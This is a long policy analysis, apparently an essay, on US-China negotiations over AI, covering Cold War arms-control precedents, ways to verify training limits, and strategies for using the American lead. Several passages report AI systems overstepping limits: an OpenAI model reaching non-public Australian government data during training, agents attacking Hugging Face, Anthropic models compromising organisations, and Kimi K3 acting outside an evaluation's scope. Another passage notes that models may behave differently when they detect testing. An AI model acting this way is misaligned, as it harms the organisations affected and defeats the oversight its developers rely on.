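| INF Treaty, 1987 | None, NATO was catching up | An end to Soviet intermediate-range missiles | To cancel, later to destroy, its own | Both sides' missiles destroyed | American missiles or Gorbachev? |
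| SDI at Reykjavik, 1986 | Expected, in unproven technology | Deep cuts, with SDI research free to continue | A ten-year delay in deployment | No deal, other treaties later | Did fear of SDI help? |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Companies worth stealing from, economic power | An end to commercial theft | No sanctions, and the same promise | A promise, fewer detected intrusions, later renewed theft | American pressure or Xi's reforms? |

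### Superiority, parity or a threat?

The United States had its largest leads in atomic weapons in 1946 and, among later weapons, in MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target), but it got no agreement on either. In 1946 it asked for major concessions and expected the Soviet Union to make them first. In 1970 it valued its MIRV lead too highly to want a deal. The danger in Bessent's advice to stay ahead is that a government may refuse to trade away a lead it values, and its rival then catches up without having promised anything.

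Even Cooper, the strongest advocate of leverage here, wants the United States to arm only enough to convince its rivals that they cannot win a nuclear arms race. He writes that seeking superiority would "all but rule out" cooperative arms control. He also expects a country to bargain stubbornly if it believes its weakness is temporary, and he describes China's position in nuclear weapons this way. If Chinese leaders think the same way about AI, being months behind and catching up would make them less willing to accept limits.

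Cooper's history of proposals for a nuclear freeze shows that the United States and the Soviet Union each favoured a freeze when they had more weapons. In 1967 the United States was ahead and proposed that both countries stop where they were, while the Soviet Union wanted equal reductions. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead and favoured a freeze, while the United States wanted equal reductions. China, as the country behind in AI, would have the same objection to a proposal to stop AI development at current levels.

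Rough nuclear parity between the United States and the Soviet Union made the 1972 arms agreements easier to reach. A history published by the U.S. Department of Defense says that by then the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity. Neither country had to accept permanent inferiority by signing. But parity alone was not enough for an agreement, since the two arsenals were also roughly equal in 1983, when the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks.

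In the INF and cyber cases, Washington made a specific threat and gave the other side a way to remove it. NATO named the missiles it would deploy and the year. The threatened cyber sanctions would have hit particular Chinese companies at an embarrassing moment for Xi. In both cases the demand matched the threat fairly closely, and the United States accepted the same obligation as the other side, which made the deal easier to defend in Moscow or Beijing.

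The best evidence that superiority gives leverage is START II, a treaty outside the six. Russia was poor and disorganised when it signed the treaty in January 1993, and the terms would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Woolf, usually a sceptic, calls this an unambiguous case of the United States negotiating from strength. But the treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002. As Fearon's model of enforcement would predict, a country that accepts terms because it is weak may abandon them once it is stronger.

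### What six cases cannot prove

These six cases are famous and do not represent every time a government had a technological lead. Nobody keeps a list of the occasions when a lead discouraged a rival so completely that no negotiation took place, or when a government quietly conceded something to avoid a threat. The score also depends on which six cases are chosen; replacing Reykjavik with START II would make superiority look more effective.

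The six cases also overlap, so they are not independent tests. The ABM and MIRV cases belong to the same talks, and Reykjavik was partly an argument about the missiles that the INF Treaty later removed. Gorbachev alone accounts for much of what happened in two cases. There are too few cases to cleanly separate the many possible causes, which include leaders, budgets and fear of war. Fear of war mattered from the beginning. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first serious interest in nuclear arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which shook the leaders of both countries.

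The cases can rule out simple claims. A large lead does not reliably produce agreement, since it failed to in 1946. Threats preceded the INF and cyber agreements, but both agreements had other plausible causes.

### How AI differs

Unlike the missiles the US government bargained with, American AI does not belong to it. The government can stop Nvidia from selling chips to China, but Nvidia loses the revenue and lobbies against the restrictions. A promise to limit frontier models would require Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors to comply. The cyber agreement, whose results are the hardest to measure, is closer to the AI case in this respect, because the victims were private companies and many of the hackers may not have been government employees.

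AI changes much faster than missiles did. The talks that produced the 1972 agreements took 30 months, and START took nine years. The American lead in AI models is perhaps three to seven months, so talks as long as those of 1969–72 would last four to ten times as long as the lead. The lead in chips is three to four years, which is closer to the lead in MIRVs that Nixon and Kissinger had time to trade but did not.

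Missiles also had no civilian use, so destroying them saved money and inconvenienced nobody outside the armed forces. The chips and models that worry generals are also used by hospitals, banks and shops, so a limit on AI would cost both countries more than a limit on warheads did. But civilian demand gives Washington leverage it never had with Moscow, because the Soviet Union did not need to buy its missiles from the United States.

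The United States and the Soviet Union could eventually stop building more nuclear weapons because each could already destroy the other. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that more power no longer necessarily brought more political strength. Neither the United States nor China has identified a point at which more AI would stop being useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

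## Which AI agreements could be checked and enforced?

American leverage might get China to sign an agreement without getting it to comply. Compliance depends on how soon a breach would be discovered and what the other side could do about it. Governments could already check a rule about publicly released models, but they have no reliable way to check a strict limit on training. A promise to keep humans in command of weapons may never be checkable, though both governments might keep it anyway.

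### Warning of incidents

A government breaks this promise if it learns of a serious incident that could harm the other country and keeps quiet. The victim may notice the incident but be unable to show that the other government knew. EconoTimes reported that during a training exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. If a Chinese company's model did this to an American agency, investigators might trace the intrusion within days or weeks. They would probably need an informer or an intercepted message to find out when Beijing learned of it.

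Workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the 1986 explosion, before Moscow had announced anything. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Fallout crosses borders, but an AI accident may stay inside a company's network, where the other country might not detect it. Each side can easily test a line for reporting AI accidents by sending messages over it, but checking whether the other side reports its accidents is harder.

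### Sharing test methods

A government could cheat on an agreement to share AI tests by handing over second-rate tests and keeping the good ones. The recipient can try out the tests it gets within days, but it cannot tell what the other government kept back. Test results are harder to check than the tests themselves. If Washington said that an unreleased American model had passed, Beijing would have to take its word. Results for Chinese open-weight models are easier to check, because American and British government testers download the models without needing permission.

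Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that American institutions write the standards for American products and that outsiders can't see who did the assessments. Dong wants tests that third parties can repeat, and warns that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

The most useful tests of AI models are also the most sensitive to share. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says some of the most valuable things the two countries could share are methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, think shared protocols and research on verification are better areas for rivals to cooperate on than tests for biological and similar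 dangers. They also cite a success from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

### Humans in command of weapons

A weapon that attacks without the human approval the agreement requires would violate it. An outside observer might not be able to identify such a weapon, because the same drone can wait for approval or attack without it, depending on its software. The other side would most likely learn of the violation from a defector, or after an attack that happened too fast for anyone to have approved it.

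The two governments would also have to agree on what they had promised. The Pentagon's 2012 definition puts a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise each target. Someone who can only step in to stop an attack is "on the loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen will work.

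According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. This is more plausible for nuclear weapons than for drones and missile defences, where speed matters more. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that governments recognise that such agreements are hard to verify, and that they manage the risk through self-imposed limits.

### Barring help with biological weapons

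A company could violate this rule by releasing a model that helps people make a biological weapon, and a state could do so by using AI in a secret weapons programme. A dangerous release would be fairly easy to catch, because testers could download an open-weight model the day it came out and have results within days or weeks. But by then anyone else could have downloaded it, so an effective rule would have to require testing before release.

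Such a rule would not cover everything people do with a model afterwards. For example, a small team can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, using few chips. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The paper leaves out smaller activity because checking it would take more precise methods and could mean intruding on consumer hardware.

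A secret state AI programme could go undetected for years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments got a detailed picture of that programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

### Limiting large training runs

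A developer could break a training limit in a hidden data centre, or in a known one by misreporting what its chips were doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The strictest of the four limits comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would also monitor clusters of more than 16 H100 chips.

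How quickly a hidden site could break a limit depends on its size:

time = limit / (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, assuming it uses 16-bit numbers and reaches 40% of its top speed.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
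| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The loosest compute limit would be far easier to enforce than the strictest, because inspectors would need to worry only about very large hidden sites. Under the strictest limit, a site of 10,000 chips could finish a banned run before anyone had studied the satellite photographs. But a loose limit would also allow more dangerous models. As developers learn to do more with less compute, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they could no longer find violators.

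### Why inspection threatens secrets

Inspectors could learn things that satellite images don't show, but a government may have good reason to keep them out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Each side has to reveal enough for the other to detect cheating, but not so much that the other would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

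Leaving out their adjustment for time, a country will keep an agreement if

[p + q × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and q is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, c is the cost of trying, and R is what the cheater would lose if the agreement ended. Suppose G is 200, c is 2 and R is 40. To deter cheating, q must be at least 39% if p is 10%, and at least 94% if p is 20%. AI is a difficult case because a hidden training run could succeed within weeks, before the other side could respond.

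Governments can sometimes verify compliance without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit the building of large warships because spies could check compliance. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of exposing its weaknesses. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It kept obstructing them after it had suspended its weapons programmes, so it never reassured anyone.

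AI data centres are very hard to inspect. Inspectors at a uranium plant can measure enrichment, which helps them tell reactor fuel from bomb material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and banned computations leave no such physical trace. To tell them apart, inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing, which could expose the model's weights, the training methods and customers' data. Anyone with access to the weights could copy the model, a risk that has no equivalent in counting warheads.

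American companies have the better models, so they have more to lose if inspections lead to theft, and this risk to the United States grows with its lead. China would not want Americans to see how many smuggled Nvidia chips it has, since Washington would use the information to shut down the smuggling.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to reach when outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. AI fits that description well. The National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative American research group, goes further and says that applying arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI is a category error. This is a serious objection to training limits, but it doesn't apply to incident warnings because they don't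 require counting.

### Ways to check a training limit

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm both that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country is not doing any undeclared computing.

#### Counting chips

A large hidden site is hard to build if a verifier knows how many chips exist and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could account for all but perhaps a million.

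New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But Huawei's chips increasingly come from Chinese factories, which outsiders could not monitor without Beijing's permission. If an American estimate of Huawei's 2026 output were 10% too low, the uncounted chips would equal about 88,000 H100s in computing power, more than Huawei's entire Horinger campus.

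#### Watching data centres from outside

Outside monitoring already works for large data centres and needs no permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusual on a building of that size. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

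Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records would help, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could evade a treaty by putting data centres under the sea, and notes that it remains unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale that frontier training requires.

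#### Checking the records of a training run

During training, a developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. A verifier then picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations and checks that they produce the next saved copy. If the developer has falsified a share f of the intervals and the verifier repeats n of them,

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

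If a developer falsifies 5% of the intervals, a verifier who repeats 50 intervals has a 92% chance of catching at least one that was falsified. The verifier must also confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, or the developer could submit accurate records of one run and hide another.

Much of this is still experimental. Chips do not always produce the same result twice, so a verifier has to allow small differences, and a country could try to hide cheating within them. To repeat the work without leaking it, the two countries would also need a small computing cluster that both trusted. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo describes a pilot it is building on a single rack of Nvidia H200s.

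#### Devices on or near the chips

Some AI chips already have security features that can confirm which software they are running. In principle, such a chip could keep a protected log of its work. But Nvidia is American and Huawei is Chinese, so each government would suspect a hidden flaw in chips designed by the other country's company.

Separate devices could avoid some of that suspicion if both sides inspected them. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, and power meters would show how hard the chips were working. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that sits where a cluster connects to the outside world and captures the traffic for later checking, but the design is still only schematic. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment, and a government-funded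 team is trying to defeat that equipment.

Nuclear inspectors under the INF Treaty had a similar problem. They had to confirm, without looking inside a canister, that it did not hold a banned missile. They used a device that measured the neutrons coming through the canister's wall, which differed between the banned missile and a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the device and argues that AI has nothing comparable yet. In Coe and Vaynman's model, governments could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing else of military use, so a similar device for AI could allow agreements that are not possible now.

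Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions to every technical problem they identify, but they expect that cheaters could get around both the chip features and the separate devices until research advances substantially. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that controls built into chips could take several years to develop and deploy.

Using whistleblowers, interviews and spies to detect violations requires no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large training run needs a sizeable staff, so more people could report a violation, but an engineer who informed on a secret Chinese military project would be taking an extreme risk.

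### Could chip supply be the penalty?

Washington could promise China a regular supply of chips for as long as it kept an agreement. The penalty for a breach would then be the loss of new chips, because the ones already delivered would go on working. Suppose an agreement let China buy 500,000 H200s a year, and count each as one H100-equivalent:

share of new supply lost = American sales / (American sales + Chinese output)

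China would lose 36% of its new supply in a cut-off, based on Huawei's output in 2026. If Huawei's output reached 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, Epoch AI's upper limit for that year, China would lose less than 3%. To keep the loss at 36%, Washington would have to sell China about 10 million H200s a year by then, which would itself considerably narrow the gap in compute.

Halting chip sales also works as a penalty only if China is buying. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, so there is little trade to cut off. Chips that stopped working unless Washington renewed a licence would be a much stronger penalty, but this is exactly the kind of backdoor Chinese officials fear. Rented compute doesn't have this problem, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer the same day.

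A government that detects a breach may still hesitate to punish it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that revealing evidence of a violation can make the next one harder to detect, for instance by exposing a spy. The evidence may also be ambiguous, and American chip companies would lose sales if the US cut off chip exports to China.

China would also want a way to penalize American breaches. It can already restrict rare earth exports, which would hurt the United States sooner than a chip cut-off would hurt China.

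### What is feasible now?

Incident warnings are feasible if both governments accept that some failures to warn will go undetected. The two governments can also share general test methods and apply agreed tests to any model that is publicly sold or downloadable. A rule against releasing models that help with biological weapons would be the most demanding measure they could largely check today, and Beijing has the power to enforce it on Chinese companies if it wants to. They can promise to keep humans in command of weapons, but neither should plan its defences assuming the other complies.

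A strict limit on training is not feasible yet. A limit as loose as 10²⁷ operations might be partly checkable, since satellites and intelligence agencies would probably notice a very large new site. But that would not show what the known data centres, which contain most of the chips, were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Until the monitoring devices work, the United States will have no reliable way to check whether China has paused.

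The two countries could build and test those devices together before agreeing on any limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, discusses how to organise research that both sides would trust. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. If verification for AI takes even a third as long, it will arrive after 2030, when cutting off American chips may no longer be much of a penalty.

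## What should the United States do with its lead?

Nobody can yet verify whether a country is complying with a strict limit on AI training, so American officials have to decide what to do with their lead before they know whether China would comply. They could keep the lead and accept no limits, widen it and then offer China terms, trade some of it for commitments, keep talks about AI risk separate from trade, or rely on each country's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects. Some people support more than one of these options. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how long the lead will last.

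### What a bigger lead might buy

People who worry about AI accidents often want the United States to stay ahead because a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made a simple model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the first to finish wins. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

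A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader picks a safety level of s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − d, which gives it a score of about s − d. Letting the leader win gives the follower s × (1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than d / e, and the leader can safely choose

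safety level = lead / enmity (at most 1)

We can apply this to the United States and China by dividing the US lead in months by the months of extra work that full safety would take. Nobody knows how long that work would take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. The table shows the chance of avoiding a disaster if the work takes 18 months or five years.

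| Lead | 18 months, enmity 1 | 18 months, enmity 0.5 | 5 years, enmity 1 | 5 years, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 67% | 10% | 20% |
| 12 months | 67% | 100% | 20% | 40% |

These percentages show that halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, though they are not forecasts. If Washington doubled its lead in a way that also doubled the enmity, it would be no safer.

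The result depends on strong assumptions. The leader has to believe in the danger, or it will use its lead for something else. There has to be a point after which catching up is useless. The follower has to be unable to learn from the leader, but Chinese developers do learn from American models. The leader's nearest rival also has to be the other country. Anthropic's closest competitor is usually OpenAI, so a lead over China gives neither company time to be careful unless the American companies also restrain each other.

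Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that can see a rival just behind it has more reason to cut corners than one that has to guess where its rivals are. If the American and Chinese governments shared the results of their AI tests without agreeing on any limits, they could make a close race more dangerous.

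### Keep the lead and accept no limits

Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his own leadership and regulatory powers were enough protection, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. On the morning of Xi's visit he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), Roytburg reported. Earlier that month, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026).

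Three beliefs support this position: the winner of the AI race will gain a nearly permanent advantage, the United States can handle the dangers on its own, and China would exploit any American restraint. The administration has set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release, but it treats this as a domestic matter, not as something to negotiate with China.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in models would decide everything, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. The summer's incidents make this a fair question. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations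 in July.

Supporters of the administration can answer that nobody was hurt, and that limits on American companies would do nothing about Chinese accidents. The German Marshall Fund notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. The point about Chinese accidents is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a poor one against a joint limit, since a Chinese accident could harm Americans.

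The administration also approved the sale of H200s to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. It would hardly have done so if it believed Bessent's statement that nothing else would matter if China won.

### Widen the lead, then offer terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should race ahead and secure its laboratories against Chinese spies. The United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win decisively. Beijing would accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology, and Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share AI's peaceful benefits. He also wanted a lead large enough that the United States could give up some of it to get safety right.

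Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage by securing its supply chain and denying chips to adversaries. It would use AI for military superiority (the "stick") and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged Trump to establish "a historic advantage."

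He explained that month why he thought parity would be dangerous. Even if the two countries had equal AI systems, he expected China to put more of its talent and money into military uses, and its industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes a passage in which he argued that without millions of chips, China would be unable to match the United States, "at least temporarily". His company later described two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic prefers, democracies have a commanding lead because Washington tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. In the other, Washington did not do this, and China is close behind.

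By 2026 Amodei had added limits at home, but he kept the rest. His June essay still proposed a democratic coalition that shares supply chains and denies them to adversaries, according to The Decoder. In September he proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
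3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Bauschard also asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. China's likely reaction is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a country told that it is about to lose for good has strong reason to race, steal or sabotage first. The plan's final promise of non-interference is also hard to believe, because Beijing would know before signing that a United States that had won decisively would be under little pressure to keep it.

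Defenders reply that China would keep racing even if the United States held back. They also expect the lead to grow. If AI systems do more and more of the research, the country with the most compute can run the most of them, and a lead of years in chips could become a much larger lead in models. According to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, strict controls assume that American technology will always be better than everyone else's. Opponents of that assumption believe that strict controls encourage competing technologies, which might end up ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and disputes the zero-sum idea that whoever first builds human-level AI wins.

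### Trade some of the lead for commitments

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposed *Chips for Peace* in 2024. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with one another, and keep advanced chips from non-members that might undercut the rules. O'Keefe wrote it mainly for the United States and its allies. Later proposals include China. Mallaby, for instance, would loosen chip rules in return for safety cooperation, and Scher and his colleagues designed a coalition that the United States and China would lead together.

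This position appeals to people who expect the lead to shrink whatever Washington does. They must also believe that China wants the chips and that its promises can be checked.

O'Keefe took the name from President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953. The history of that programme is also the best argument against the idea. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it also spread nuclear technology. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Chips are even easier to divert because no one has to rebuild them.

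China may not want to trade at all. In the article on shared rules, Khalid writes that technological self-sufficiency "is not a Chinese preference available for trade". Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s supports his claim, although Washington had not asked for a safety commitment in return. If China broke an agreement, the United States could withdraw rented compute more easily than chips, but a government that values self-sufficiency might object to renting for that reason.

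### Keep talks about risk apart from trade

MacCarthy and Schonander want to leave export controls out of the AI talks, and Khalid would also leave out the dispute over distillation. The two governments share some dangers, so neither should have to make concessions to get the other to discuss them. A government that ties those talks to trade makes its own safety depend on bargaining over goods such as soybeans. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman make a related case for steady dialogue despite the wider rivalry. Edelman has spent seven years in unofficial US-China meetings on AI and national security.

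Khalid reported that the planned agenda for September had three parts: joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, a plan for labs in both countries to police themselves and share threat data, and the American complaints about copying. He would replace the third with rules of conduct, such as which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each side does when an autonomous system acts without orders. He thinks the copying charge is both distracting and weak. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with knowledge taken from Anthropic's Fable 5, but Moonshot released K3 only fifteen days after Anthropic restored global access to Fable. Engineers doubted that anyone could collect the data, train a model that large and release it in that time.

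The Cold War offers some support for keeping governance talks separate from other disputes. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon mined the harbour at Haiphong in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Soviet leaders received him anyway and signed the ABM Treaty. Arms control was not always kept separate. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote on the SALT II arms treaty, and the Senate never ratified it. Even so, both countries largely kept to the treaty's limits for several years.

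If the two countries keep AI talks separate from other issues, they can agree only on what both already want. That is enough to set up a channel for handling incidents, but probably not to limit AI development, since a limit could hurt either country far more than the agreement alone helped it. Washington also cannot keep the issues separate on its own, because China can suspend the AI talks over an unrelated dispute. Supporters of separate talks can accept these points. Dylan Welch, who wrote the German Marshall Fund article, expected little from the September summit and thought its value lay in channels the two countries would need later.

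### Rely on mutual vulnerability

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that AI projects are easy to damage. If one country tried to dominate AI, its rivals could spy on the project, disrupt training runs with cyberattacks or, in the worst case, bomb the data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect such an attempt to succeed. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists.

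To keep deterrence stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear which actions would bring which response, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the United States less dependent on Taiwan for chips.

On this view, a large lead is less useful than it looks because China would have more reason to attack as the United States came closer to dominance. American projects are also better targets, since the largest American data centres are far bigger than any known Chinese one. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, China might negotiate seriously even if the American lead disappeared, because each country can hurt the other.

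This kind of deterrence depends on seeing the threat in time. Unlike a missile launch, progress towards a dominant AI is gradual, and a laboratory can hide it. Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined country. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Bombing a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers, so each government may doubt that the other would do it.

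Defenders can reply that even an uncertain threat can make a government cautious. An official who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of losing a hundred-billion-dollar site may prefer an agreement. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for bombs. But a government that feared cyberattacks would also improve its security, and successful defences would gradually remove the vulnerability the arrangement depends on.

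### What Altman and Amodei asked for

Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked governments for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Roytburg reported that Altman also said OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again.

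Amodei began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He then wanted systems that would let governments assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for serious incidents. In Xinhua's summary, he did not ask the Council for a limit on development, although his essay that month had called for a slower pace.

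The UN Security Council heard mainly from American companies at its meeting on AI. Before the meeting, Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to speak, but The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. At the meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI, and China called for shared governance.

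On 30 November both companies published proposals on the pace of development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They favour measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

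Altman and Brockman want "every frontier lab" to commit to human control. Taken literally, that includes Moonshot and DeepSeek. But a perplexity limit would be hard to apply to a company that did not want to reveal its unreleased models, and even harder if that company were in another country. OpenAI's broader policy is to start with domestic rules. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States must set credible standards itself if it is going to lead internationally, and that compatible international standards should cover when development should slow or stop. Altman's emphasis has changed since he told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make sure a democratic vision for AI prevailed over an authoritarian one.

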